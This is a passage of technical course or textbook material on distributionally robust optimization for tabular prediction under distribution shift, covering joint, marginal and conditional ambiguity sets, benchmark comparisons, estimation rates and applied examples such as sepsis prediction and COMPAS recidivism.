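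The four-cell classifier shows how training on a worst-case distribution can do this damage. In its KL worst case, the more common outcome among old people reverses in both regions. A tree model trained on that distribution to predict separately for each cell would learn the reversed outcomes. Its error there would be about 34%, compared with 50% for the original classifier. In the original population, however, its error would be 75% among old northerners and 65% among old southerners, compared with 25% and 35% for the original classifier. The average error would double from 20% to 40%.

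This is a harsh test of DRO, though, because DRO doesn't normally pass its worst-case distribution on to another kind of model. The distribution comes from one model's mistakes, and a tree trained on the same data would make different mistakes and so have a different worst case. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the worst-case distribution represents the 50 states poorly, but it doesn't show that the DRO model itself would do as badly in those states. DRO is also supposed to improve accuracy in the worst state, and an official responsible for each state separately might accept lower average accuracy in return.

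Part of the mismatch may be that the ambiguity sets are too large. The drops in the table run from about 6 to 22 points. For a classifier with an error of 20%, the KL radius of 0.5 that Hu and colleagues used in their experiments allows the error to reach about 66%, a rise of 46 points. The joint set of all subpopulations with a share of at least a quarter allows an error of 80%. To limit the worst-case rise to 22 points, the modeller would need a KL radius of about 0.125, or a smallest share of just under a half.

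A smaller radius makes the shift milder, but the worst case still adds weight wherever the model was wrong. Real Y|X-shifts can be much more local. Liu and colleagues found large changes between California and Puerto Rico among college-educated people in business and educational jobs. A joint set can include a change like that, but if it also includes worse changes, the worst case will be one of them. Marginal DRO avoids the reversals, but it also excludes the shift that caused most of the drop in five of the seven settings.

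The worst case also depends on what counts as a loss. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) studies programmes that use predictions to allocate something scarce, such as a treatment or help for people at risk of unemployment. It reports that the worst-case distribution gives more weight to different people depending on how performance is measured. A job programme with 100 places shows why this could happen. A large error in somebody's predicted risk doesn't change who gets help if that person would have been far down the list anyway, while a small error near the hundredth place can send the help to the wrong person. A worst case built from average prediction error may concentrate on the first kind of mistake, so even a realistic one can be the wrong one to guard against.

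A modeller can inspect the worst case before relying on it. The Python library *DRO* (2025) includes a tool that generates the worst-case distribution for a fitted model. The modeller could compare that distribution's age structure, or its outcome rates within each occupation, with those of a few real populations. If most college graduates in the worst case earn less than people who left school early, and this is true of no known population, the ambiguity set is probably too wide or allows the wrong kinds of shift.

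### Do robust methods do better on real shifts?

An unrealistic worst case can still lead to a good model, as the link between Wasserstein sets and regularization shows. So it matters how DRO models themselves perform in new populations.

In the 2023 version, Liu and colleagues tested CVaR sets and another f-divergence set, both with and without the outlier removal of DORO. They also tested Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst of several labelled groups. For each pair of populations, they tried 200 configurations of each method, chose the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training population, and evaluated it on the target population. The DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven settings (moving house, taxi rides, and the resampled shift in age) and did worse than other methods in the other four. Tree ensembles, such as XGBoost, did well in six of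 the seven. They lost about as much accuracy between populations as the other methods, but were more accurate on the target mainly because they had fitted the training population better.

That comparison is not quite fair to DRO, because Liu and colleagues ran all the DRO methods on neural networks. When a DRO network loses to an ordinary tree ensemble, the reason may be the network. Namkoong's slides partly address this objection with a later analysis of 10,000 DRO models, including trees, linear models and neural networks. The analysis relates accuracy to the model class, the distance and radius of the ambiguity set, the share of the shift that is a Y|X-shift, and how the configuration was chosen, while controlling for fixed differences between tasks and states. Model class mattered most, by a wide margin. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent, since what helped on income did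 not reliably help on health coverage. DRO was also unreliable when judged only by accuracy in the worst state, which is more damaging because that is where DRO should have its advantage.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* reaches the same conclusion with more methods and data. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the model class and settings had a larger effect than the ambiguity set or its radius.

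The analysis compared standard ambiguity sets, which differ in their distance and radius, and nobody had fitted them to the application. It therefore doesn't show that the choice of set hardly matters. In Namkoong's own case studies, accuracy varied a lot with which variables could shift. The results are evidence against using a standard set without fitting it to the application, and they give a modeller good reason to try a tree ensemble before spending weeks tuning the radius.

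The method for choosing the settings may also have hurt DRO's performance. Liu and colleagues picked each configuration by its accuracy in the training population. That rule tends to favour settings that behave like ERM, because protecting against other populations usually lowers accuracy in the training population. Choosing by the worst subgroup, or by the smallest gap between subgroups, made no significant difference on the income task from California to Puerto Rico. But when they chose by accuracy on held-out data from Puerto Rico, both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles improved markedly. Some of the DRO configurations were evidently good for Puerto Rico, but they could not be identified from the Californian data.

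Reweighting cannot add people who are absent from the training data, so an ambiguity set that only reweights those data may not contain the target distribution. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) avoids this problem by training on 95% of the Californian census records and 10% of those from Mississippi, a state with much lower incomes, and testing on the remaining records from both states. DRO with a KL set could in principle prepare for the test population by giving more weight to the Mississippians in the training data. This setting is more favourable to DRO than a move to a state that is missing from the training data, so a good result in it would not automatically carry over to the harder case.

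Evidence from outside the testbed is older or more limited. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner and colleagues (2023) assembled 15 binary prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with its own shift, and compared ordinary models with robust learning methods. Gardner concludes in a doctoral thesis that includes TableShift, *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (2024), that simple, standard models with low error in the training population are as robust as any. This supports Liu and colleagues' main point, that robust methods bring no clear gain, across a wider range of subjects.

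The two projects' results seem to conflict on how useful accuracy in the training population is. Gardner's result suggests that a modeller can pick the model with the lowest error in that population and expect it to do well elsewhere. In the WhyShift settings with strong Y|X-shifts, this accuracy was a poor guide. Milder Y|X-shifts in TableShift could explain the difference, but confirming this would require decomposing its 15 shifts in the same way. The results are also partly compatible, since a rule can work on average over many tasks and fail badly on a few.

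Both benchmarks mostly concern moves from one place or group to another, but many organisations use a model on the same kind of people a year later. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) draws attention to this gap and cites the benchmark TabReD, whose creators argue that all tabular data change over time. Liu and colleagues found a prominent X-shift in only one natural setting, the shift over time in New York from 2010 to 2017, where the Y|X-shift caused only 13% of the drop in performance. If that is typical, marginal DRO would suit a lender or a hospital better than joint DRO, which guards against changes that rarely happen to them. A single state over seven years is not enough to settle this, especially since the economy and health policy can also change the outcome.

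Cases from business and medicine show that large losses occur outside census data, but few include a test of DRO. The *Week 2* lecture describes a sepsis warning system that its vendor developed on 400,000 patients from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals later used it. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Without a decomposition, we can't tell how much of that failure came from a change in the patients and how much from a change in the relation between their records and the disease.

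*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US online retailer that used a model to predict which customers would leave. A few months later, the company found that the model performed much worse for customers who joined after a marketing campaign. Because the retailer had planned the campaign, it could have had some idea in advance of which customer characteristics would change.

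## How can robustness be limited to shifts in chosen covariates?

Marginal DRO suits a modeller who expects the mix of people to change but the outcome to depend on their covariates as before. The training method that Duchi and colleagues published in *Operations Research* in 2023 protects every large enough group that the covariates can define. A modeller can narrow this protection to groups defined by a few chosen covariates.

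### The set of subpopulations and its worst case

The modeller first chooses α₀, the smallest share of the population that a protected group may have. The ambiguity set then contains the covariate distribution of every group with at least that share of the training population. As before, this means that no covariate value may have a weight above 1/α₀:

$$\mathcal{U}_X=\Big\{Q:\ \frac{dQ}{dP_X}(x)\le\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\ \text{ for every } x\Big\}.$$

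Here P_X is the distribution of covariates in the training data, and the ratio is the weight that Q gives to people with covariates x. Nobody has to list the groups or record who belongs to them. This helps US lenders, for example, who are allowed to ask applicants about race only to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

Write r(x) for the model's expected loss among people with covariates x, which statisticians call the conditional risk. Marginal DRO picks the model for which the worst average of r is lowest:

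$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_X}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[r_\theta(X)],\qquad r_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid X=x].$$

For a fixed model, the worst group consists of the people with the highest expected losses, so the supremum is the CVaR of the conditional risk. Duchi and colleagues use its dual form, which is the earlier CVaR formula with r in place of the observed losses, and which searches over one number instead of over distributions:

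$$R_X(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_\theta(X)-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

In the four-cell example with α₀ = 0.25, this gives 35%, compared with 80% under joint DRO. The dual also simplifies training because, if the loss is convex in θ, the modeller can minimize over θ and η together as a single convex problem.

Restricting the shift to the covariates also lets the set include large shifts without making the solution as conservative. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) considers a case where the mean of a normally distributed covariate moves while the outcome's dependence on it stays the same. A ball that ignores this structure has to be very large to cover the new population, and its solution becomes more conservative as the mean moves further. Covering a shift of one standard deviation requires a KL radius of 0.5. For a classifier with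 an error of 20%, the worst-case error over a joint ball of that radius is about 66%, as we saw in the previous section.

### Estimating an expected loss from one outcome per person

The dual formula needs r(x), but the data contain only losses. If a table records age, income, occupation and address, few people match on all four, so most covariate values have only one outcome.

Dividing people into finer groups can inflate an estimate of worst-case error. Suppose a classifier errs on 20% of people whatever their covariates, so no covariate shift can change its error. A modeller with 9,600 records estimates the error of the worst quarter of the population by averaging the losses within groups. With four regions of 2,400 people each, the worst region will appear to have an error of about 21%. With 1,600 combinations of region, age, sex and occupation, and six people in each, the worst quarter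 of the combinations will appear to have an error of about 41%. If every person's combination is unique, the estimate is 80%, which is the joint worst case. The estimate rises because average losses vary more by chance in smaller groups.

Collecting more outcomes for each covariate value would solve this. Duchi and colleagues show that with n covariate values and m outcomes for each, the estimate's error shrinks at the rate 1/√min(m, n). Collecting multiple outcomes is feasible when people label words or images, since several annotators can label the same item, but not for patients or borrowers.

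For such cases, Duchi and colleagues start from an identity that doesn't contain r:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_\theta(X)-\eta,0)\big]=\sup_{h:\,\mathcal{X}\to[0,1]}\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(\ell(\theta;X,Y)-\eta)\big].$$

The function h assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each combination of covariates. The best h is 1 where the expected loss exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. Because h may depend only on covariates, random variation in loss averages out among people who share the same covariates. But in a finite dataset where no two people share the same covariates, an unrestricted h can select exactly the people whose observed losses exceed η, which gives the same result as joint DRO.

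The remedy is to require h to be smooth, so that people with similar covariates get similar weights. A smooth h cannot give a misclassified patient a high weight and a nearly identical, correctly classified patient a low one. This assumes that the expected loss is also smooth, specifically L-Lipschitz, meaning that two people's expected losses differ by at most L times the distance between their covariates.

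Smoothness alone creates a new problem, because the best h jumps from 0 to 1 and no smooth function can do that. The estimate is then too low, and some groups may have higher losses than it allows. Duchi and colleagues therefore replace the mean by a mean of p-th powers, with p between 1 and 2. With p = 2, which worked best in their simulations, the criterion is

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_\theta(X)-\eta,0)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\right\}.$$

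This is never lower than the CVaR, because a root mean square is never lower than a mean. The best h for it is proportional to max(r − η, 0), which is smooth whenever r is, so requiring h to be smooth now does little harm.

The drawback of this criterion is a wider ambiguity set. Duchi and colleagues link the criterion to sets that limit a Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. With p = 2, the mean square of the weights may be as high as 1/α₀². A group with share s has weights whose mean square is 1/s, so the criterion protects groups down to a share of α₀² instead of α₀. In the four-cell example with α₀ = 0.5, it gives 35% where the CVaR gives 30%. When Duchi and colleagues trained with α₀ = 0.15 in a simulation and tested on the worst 5%, only the version with p = 2 still did reasonably well, probably because it protects groups down to a share of 0.15², or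 about 2%.

On a sample of n records, the root-mean-square term becomes the lowest value, over non-negative numbers Bᵢⱼ, of

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max\Big(\ell_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta,\;0\Big)^2\right)^{1/2}+\frac{L}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|\,B_{ij}.$$

Each Bᵢⱼ transfers loss from record i to record j, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. The modeller tunes ε, a small tolerance, together with L. If a patient with a high loss has neighbours with low losses, the minimization can spread the high loss over the neighbours with little penalty, so it has little effect on the fit. If a whole neighbourhood has high losses, moving them elsewhere incurs a large penalty, so they remain and the model has to fit those patients better.

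The method reduces to ERM when L = 0, because loss can be transferred between people without penalty, and becomes joint DRO when L is infinite, because no loss can be transferred. Marginal DRO lies between the two, and by choosing L the modeller has to decide how similar two people must be to count as the same kind of person.

### How much data the method needs

Duchi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained model's loss on its worst group is at most the lowest value of the criterion that any model could achieve, plus an error (apart from a term that depends on ε). With d covariates, this error shrinks at the rate

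$$n^{-\frac{p-1}{d+1}}.$$

For p = 2, halving the error takes 2^(d+1) times as much data, which is 8 times with two covariates and about 2,000 times with ten. ERM and joint DRO need only about four times as much, regardless of the number of covariates.

A better estimator could improve these numbers but not remove the problem. *Distributionally Robust Losses* (2020), another version of the paper, proves that if a modeller assumes only that the expected loss is smooth, every method's worst-case error shrinks slowly when there are many covariates. With ten covariates and a Lipschitz expected loss, that error cannot shrink faster than n to the power −2/11, so halving it takes at least about 45 times as much data.

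The slow rate applies mainly to overestimation. For a given model, the possible underestimate shrinks like n^(−1/4), regardless of the number of covariates. So with many covariates and few data, marginal DRO tends to be too pessimistic. *Distributionally Robust Losses* notes that in higher dimensions marginal DRO behaves more like joint DRO, and fewer values of L work well.

### Results against ERM and joint DRO

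The simulations extend the regression example from the first section, in which ERM neglects a 15% minority, by adding covariates that have no effect on the outcome. Duchi and colleagues trained with α₀ = 0.3 and measured the loss on the worst 5%. With one or ten covariates, marginal DRO was clearly better than ERM and joint DRO once the sample reached about 500 records. With 50 covariates, it did worse than joint DRO only in the smallest sample, of 100 records, and it beat both alternatives in samples above 1,000. Its loss also stayed within 1.2 times that of the best possible model for every group size they tested. The theoretical rate is evidently too pessimistic for this problem.

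However, they tuned L on 1,000 held-out covariate values with 100 outcomes each. A modeller with one outcome per person, the situation the method is meant for, could not do this.

In the first test on real data, a model predicted how similar two words are from 1,989 human ratings, with 13 annotators for each pair. All the methods had a low average error. On the worst 5% or so of pairs, ERM's predictions were close to random, joint DRO cut the error by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further. This is a favourable case, because the repeated ratings again helped to tune L. The ratings also depend on little besides the words, so the outcome's dependence on the covariates is unlikely to change.

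The recidivism test is closer to the tabular problems in the rest of this subject. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the COMPAS data with α₀ = 0.4 and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data. For each of seven binary attributes, they divided the test set into people with and without the attribute and recorded the higher of the two groups' errors. The next table gives ERM's error in per cent and each DRO method's change from it in percentage points. The last column comes from an earlier draft, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong's *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*.

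| Attribute | ERM | Joint DRO (CVaR) | Marginal DRO, L = 0.001 | Marginal DRO, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | −1.1 | +1.0 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +5.1 | −1.8 | +0.6 |

Joint DRO did worse than ERM on every attribute, and a version with p = 2 did worse still, adding between 4 and 11 points. The comparison takes the worse-off half each time, so this is the second kind of over-conservatism, in which a model does worse even for the people it should protect. This agrees with what Zhai and colleagues found with joint methods on COMPAS.

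Marginal DRO with L = 0.001 lowered the error on six of the seven attributes. The exception was the split between the young and everybody else, where ERM's error was highest. The paper's text gives the largest reduction as 3 points, between young and old, but its table shows 2.6 points, for people of another race. With L = 10, the results are closer to the goal of a robust method. The error for the worst split fell by 2.2 points, and no other error rose by more than 1 point.

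The results for small L are also hard to interpret. Setting L = 0 gives ERM, so the advantage over ERM should fade as L approaches zero. But L = 0.001 does slightly better than L = 0.01 on all seven attributes. Part of the gain may come from something other than protecting groups, perhaps a difference in how the optimizer ran.

The last experiment tests a shift outside the ambiguity set. Duchi and colleagues trained linear models to predict a quality score from chemical measurements of 1,500 red wines, then tested them on white wines. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, and their chemistry probably differs. With α₀ = 0.15, marginal DRO still had a lower loss than ERM and joint DRO, both on all the white wines and on the worst-predicted groups of every size. This result held for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300, so careful tuning was unnecessary here.

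They had only one score per wine, so they measured the loss on the worst groups with the joint criterion, which joint DRO minimizes during training. Marginal DRO did better even on this criterion, which makes the result more impressive. The guarantee doesn't explain this result, though, because it covers only groups within the training population. Spreading losses over neighbouring records may have made the model less sensitive to odd red wines, and so more stable on new data, much as a penalty on steep slopes does. One pair of populations isn't enough to tell whether marginal DRO would generally help with shifts of this kind.

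### Letting only some covariates shift

These experiments all let every covariate shift. Duchi and colleagues point out that this may be too conservative if only some covariates will change, or if the modeller only needs the model to perform equally well across the values of one of them. Their example is a model that should work equally well everywhere but is trained on photo collections that come mostly from western Europe and the United States.

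Suppose the covariates X consist of W, which may shift, and the rest, V. The modeller applies the same method with W in the role of the covariates and (V, Y) in the role of the outcome. The model still uses all the covariates to make its predictions. Only the weights have to depend on W alone, so the worst case is a group defined by W, and within each value of W the mix of V and Y stays as it was in training. The relevant expected loss is

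$$r_W(w)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid W=w]=\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(X)\mid W=w],$$

which averages r over the covariates that the modeller dropped.

Dropping covariates can only lower the worst-case loss of a given model. To prove it, fix any η. The function max(t − η, 0) is convex in t, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality):

$$\max(r_W(W)-\eta,0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_\theta(X)-\eta,0)\mid W\big].$$

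Averaging both sides over W, dividing by α₀ and adding η gives the quantity inside the dual formula for W on the left and the one for X on the right. This inequality holds for every η, so it also holds between the minimums over η, which gives R_W ≤ R_X.

Dropping a covariate averages the expected loss over its values, which lowers the highest expected losses and therefore the worst case, which is an average over them. In the four-cell example, the old have an error of 25% in the north and 35% in the south, but both count as 30% once region is dropped. For the same reason, the joint worst case, which includes the outcome as well as the covariates, is the highest. The ordinary average error is 20%, and the worst-case error rises to 25% when region is included, 35% when age is added, and 80% when the outcome is added.

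A smaller set also makes estimation easier. If W is a region with thousands of residents, the modeller can average their losses without assuming smoothness or choosing a value for L. This explains the difference between 21% and 41% in the example with 9,600 records.

The gain is less obvious when W consists of several continuous variables. The rate that Duchi and colleagues prove depends on the total number of variables in a record, including the outcome, so treating some covariates as part of the outcome doesn't change it. But the proof isn't tight. The weights h are smooth functions of W alone, and the other variables enter only through the loss, so a sharper analysis should give a rate that depends on the dimension of W. The lower bound already depends only on the number of covariates on which the expected loss is conditioned. With two shifting covariates instead of ten, it no longer rules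 out the fast rate of ERM.

### When a covariate that shifts is left out

A lower worst-case loss is reassuring only if the mix of the dropped covariates stays the same. Suppose the modeller in the four-cell example builds the ambiguity set on region alone, with α₀ = 0.25. The worst-case error is 25%, so a hospital with an error limit of 27% approves the classifier. The hospital then uses it in a clinic where the mix of regions is as usual but all the patients are old, and the error is 30%.

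The calculation is correct, but it covers only reweightings of regions, and none of these produces a population in which everybody is old. This is so even though old people make up half of the training population, twice the smallest share that the modeller wanted to protect. The bound can fail even when region is the main change. In a clinic where every patient is from the south and 80% are old, the error is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 35 = 31%.

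A modeller can check how much including age matters by computing the worst case with and without it. Here the worst case is 25% with region alone and 35% with both covariates. As long as the outcome depends on the covariates as before, no group with a share of at least a quarter can exceed 35%, which is 10 points above the figure for region alone. If this difference is small, it hardly matters whether age is in the set. If it is large, the modeller needs a reason to believe that the age mix will stay the same in order to leave age out, and a later section discusses where such reasons can come from. The check is less useful with many covariates, because the worst case for the full set is then hard to estimate.

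Leaving a covariate out of the ambiguity set's definition doesn't always fix its overall distribution. If southerners in the training data were older than northerners, a shift towards the south would raise the average age, because only the age mix within each region stays the same. A modeller who wants to fix one variable's distribution and let another's shift conditional on it needs a different set, such as the one Subbaswamy and colleagues use, which the next section describes.

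### Shifts that remain uncovered even with every covariate in the set

Marginal DRO cannot represent a Y|X-shift, whichever covariates the modeller includes. It therefore offers no guarantee for most of the moves between US states in the previous section, although it may still produce a better model, as it did for the wines.

Unmeasured variables are a common cause of such shifts, and Duchi and colleagues offer a partial remedy for them. Let C be an unmeasured variable, such as income in the recidivism data. The modeller assumes that knowing C would change nobody's expected loss by more than δ:

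$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X,C]\,\big|\le\delta.$$

The set then includes every group defined by X and C together that has a share of at least α₀. Since the expected loss given X and C is at most r(X) + δ, the worst case can exceed R_X by at most δ. In the four-cell example, a δ of 5 points limits the worst case to 40%, far below the joint figure of 80%. Their estimator becomes marginal DRO when δ is zero and joint DRO as δ goes to infinity.

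In a simulation with a hidden variable, models trained with this adjustment had lower worst-case losses than those trained with plain marginal DRO, roughly as expected when the assumed δ grew with the true effect. Joint DRO and ERM did worse. But the modeller has to guess δ, because it can't be estimated from data that don't include C. The assumption also allows only the distribution of C to change, so the bound fails if people with the same X and C have different outcomes in the new population.

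Marginal DRO also misses populations whose members are too rare in the training data. If a group makes up 5% of the training population and half of the people in deployment, its members need a weight of 10, but α₀ = 0.25 allows at most 4. Lowering α₀ to 0.1 would include this shift, along with many others that may never happen. No α₀ is small enough to cover people who are absent from the training data. A hospital that trained its model on adults and then opens a children's ward needs either data on children or an ambiguity set that allows records to move to new covariate values.

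## How can some relationships be held fixed while others shift?

Letting only region shift can still change the age mix. Suppose half of the people are old, and 80% of the old but only 20% of the young live in the south. With the four-cell classifier's error rates, the average error is still 20%. The worst half of this population by region is the southerners, 80% of whom are old, and their error is 31%. If the age mix had stayed at half and half, an all-southern population would have had an error of only 25%.

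To keep the age mix fixed, the modeller can split the joint distribution into factors and let only one of them change. Subbaswamy and colleagues sort the variables, including the outcome, into three groups. Z contains the variables whose distribution stays fixed, W contains those that may shift given Z, and V contains the rest. The joint distribution is then

$$P(Z)\;P(W\mid Z)\;P(V\mid W,Z),$$

and only the middle factor may change. If Z is empty and W contains all the covariates, this is marginal DRO.

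As before, the worst case is a subpopulation with share α. A function h(W, Z) between 0 and 1 determines how much of each kind of person to include. Write r(W, Z) for the expected loss given W and Z. The worst-case loss is

$$\sup_{h}\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,r(W,Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big]=\alpha .$$

The constraint makes the subpopulation include the same share α of people at every value of Z, so Z keeps its distribution.

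Suppose α = 0.5 in the original example, where the four cells are equally common. If both covariates may shift, the worst half of the population is the old, with an error of 30%. If region may shift but age stays fixed, the worst half contains half of the young and half of the old, all from the south, and the error is (15 + 35) / 2 = 25%. In the population with more old people in the south, the same ambiguity set gives a worst-case error of 22%, because only 20% of the young live in the south there and doubling their weight raises this share to at most 40%.

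### Estimating the worst case from one dataset

The dual formula for marginal DRO searches over a single threshold η. Here the threshold becomes a function of Z:

$$\min_{\eta(\cdot)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\eta(Z)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max\big(r(W,Z)-\eta(Z),0\big)\right].$$

The best η(Z) is the threshold for which a share α of people with that Z have a higher expected loss. Estimating it is a standard quantile regression problem.

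Subbaswamy and colleagues fit two machine-learning models, one for r and one for η, on part of the data and apply them to the rest. They rotate the parts so that every record gets a prediction from models that never saw it. Their estimator simplifies to

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\hat\eta(z_i)+\frac{\hat h_i}{\alpha}\big(\ell_i-\hat\eta(z_i)\big)\right],$$

where ĥᵢ is 1 if the predicted loss of record i exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. When the selected records make up exactly a share α at each Z, this is simply their average observed loss. The predicted losses determine who is in the subpopulation, while the observed losses determine how bad it is. A record cannot enter because of its own bad luck, which is what inflated the estimates for small groups in the previous section. Mistakes in selection also do little damage, because they mostly involve people close to the threshold.

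The estimate's error shrinks at the rate 1/√n if the errors of the two fitted models shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The rates for marginal DRO are slower because they assume only that the expected loss is Lipschitz. With ten variables, a model can reach n^(−1/3) only if the expected loss is much smoother than Lipschitz. Small subpopulations also need more data because the variance grows with 1/α², and a heavily smoothed model may miss a small region of high loss.

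### Test ordering at two hospitals

The main experiment tests a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data cover 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 17 features for vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. Subbaswamy and colleagues put demographics and disease status in Z and whether a laboratory test was ordered in W, then evaluated a random forest on 10,000 held-out patients.

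Because disease status is in Z, this is not a pure X-shift. The test order is one of the model's features, and doctors order tests more often for patients who seem ill. If a hospital starts testing nearly everyone, a test order becomes weaker evidence of illness, so P(Y|X) changes even though the patients are the same.

A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them instead of 11%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation with a share of 0.39 also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was about equal to the estimate for that subpopulation, and well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval. The theory guarantees only that accuracy will be no lower than the worst case, but here the worst case was also close to a shift that occurred. In the census tests, by contrast, joint DRO's worst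 case was very different from the real states.

This result comes from one pair of hospitals, though, and accuracy barely penalizes missed cases when a disease is rare. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, and the ambiguity set keeps that share fixed, so missing every case would lower accuracy by only 2.1 points. The result therefore depends mostly on false alarms.

As the worst-case subpopulations became smaller, the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test fell, which suggests the model is most at risk of doing badly in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. Another random forest, which Subbaswamy and colleagues had trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, was significantly more accurate than the ordinary one for subpopulation shares of 0.1 or less. But even doubling the ordering rate did the ordinary model little harm, and it beat qSOFA, a simple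 warning score that hospitals already use, on worst-case subpopulations of every size.

The modeller can interpret such a shift as a change of policy only if they have recorded what drives the decision. Suppose doctors order tests for patients who look unwell, and nobody records how patients look. Giving more weight to tested patients then increases the share of patients who look unwell, whereas a policy of testing everybody would add patients who look fine to the tested group.

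### Letting the outcome shift given one feature

The same factoring can produce a narrow set of Y|X-shifts when Z contains one chosen feature, W the outcome, and V the other features. The distribution of Z then stays fixed, the distribution of the outcome given Z may shift, and the distribution of the other features given Z and the outcome stays fixed.

For a binary outcome, Bayes' rule implies that such a shift multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor for everybody with the same Z. Suppose the classifier in the four-cell example predicts that all old people and no young people will fall ill. Its error rates then imply that 65% of old southerners and 15% of young southerners fall ill, or 40% of southerners overall. If the southern rate falls to 25%, the odds halve for every southerner, so the rate falls to 48% among the old and 8% among the young. No such shift can make old southerners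 healthier than young ones.

With region in Z and α = 0.5, the worst-case error is 25%. Healthy people are misclassified more often than ill ones in both regions, so the worst half contains only healthy people, with an error of 21% in the north and 29% in the south. The joint set gives 40% at the same α. Letting the outcome shift given both age and region also gives 40%, even though the mix of covariates stays fixed. Fewer than half of the predictions in each cell are wrong, so the worst case can double the weight of every error. In this example, the reduction to 25% comes entirely from limiting what the shift in the outcome can depend on.

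The 25% still comes from an odd population, in which nobody is ill and 75% are young. The population is that young because the set fixes the age mix separately among the healthy and among the ill. This would make sense for a symptom, which illness produces, but it makes less sense for age, since curing people does not change their age.

Namkoong's slides apply conditional Y|X-DRO to a move from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the distribution of health coverage given income changed most. They say the shifts affect Y and a subset of the covariates, but not which conditional distributions stay fixed. They cite the method only as "LSW'24", which is very probably *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022). The slides and the paper both use a function h for predictions and another, α(x), for thresholds, and the *DRO* library, which Namkoong co-wrote, cites the same paper for its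 conditional method.

### What the Sahoo, Lei and Wager method holds fixed

Sahoo and colleagues condition on all the covariates, so their set is wider than one for the outcome given income alone. It requires only that, at every x,

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{dQ(y\mid x)}{dP(y\mid x)}\le\Gamma .$$

The covariates have a given distribution, which may differ from the training distribution. The other features do not keep their distribution given income and the outcome. To get the narrower set in which they do, a modeller would have to make the weights depend only on income and the outcome.

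The motivation is biased sampling. The US Household Pulse Survey, which runs online, produced implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression compared with a telephone survey. Its respondents may differ from other people in ways the data don't record. Γ limits how much these differences can affect who responds among people with the same covariates.

For a given model, the worst case at each x gives weight Γ to the 1/(Γ + 1) share of outcomes with the highest losses and weight 1/Γ to the rest. With Γ = 2, the worst third counts double and the rest count half. In the four-cell example, the error rates rise to 10%, 30%, 50% and 67.5%, an average of 39%. Most predictions for old southerners are wrong, as they are with the KL ball. A set that allows any bounded change at every x therefore keeps much of the pessimism of joint DRO.

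The conditional method has a clear advantage in training, however. In an example from Sahoo and colleagues, the outcome is 4 or −4 for a quarter of people and 10 or −10 for the rest, and the positive value has a probability of two thirds in both groups. With squared error, ordinary training predicts the means, about 1.3 and 3.3. With Γ = 1.5, the negative value could be as common as the positive one, so the conditional method predicts 0 for both groups. A joint set with the same Γ puts its extra weight on the group with larger outcomes, because its errors are larger. This cuts that group's prediction to 1.0 and leaves the other at 1.3. The joint method therefore reverses the order of the two groups and gives the smaller group no protection.

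Sahoo and colleagues also report better trade-offs between accuracy in the training and target populations than the joint method gave. They tested this on intensive-care stays with synthetic shifts and on a shift from the Household Pulse Survey to the telephone survey.

Because the method minimizes the worst case separately at each x, the best unrestricted model doesn't depend on how common each x will be. The best model in a restricted class, such as linear models, can depend on this, so the modeller must know the target's covariate distribution and weight the records by it. The thresholds also need a flexible function, even when the model is simple. Namkoong's version pairs a support vector machine with a small neural network for the thresholds. The *DRO* library uses a linear function instead, which can introduce the bias that Sahoo and colleagues warn about.

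### Describing a shift with a few parameters

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, specify how a conditional distribution may change. In their main example, a model predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. The probability of a test depends on age A and disease Y. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the shifted probability is

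$$P_\delta(\text{test}\mid A,Y)=\sigma\big(\eta(A,Y)+s(Y;\delta)\big),$$

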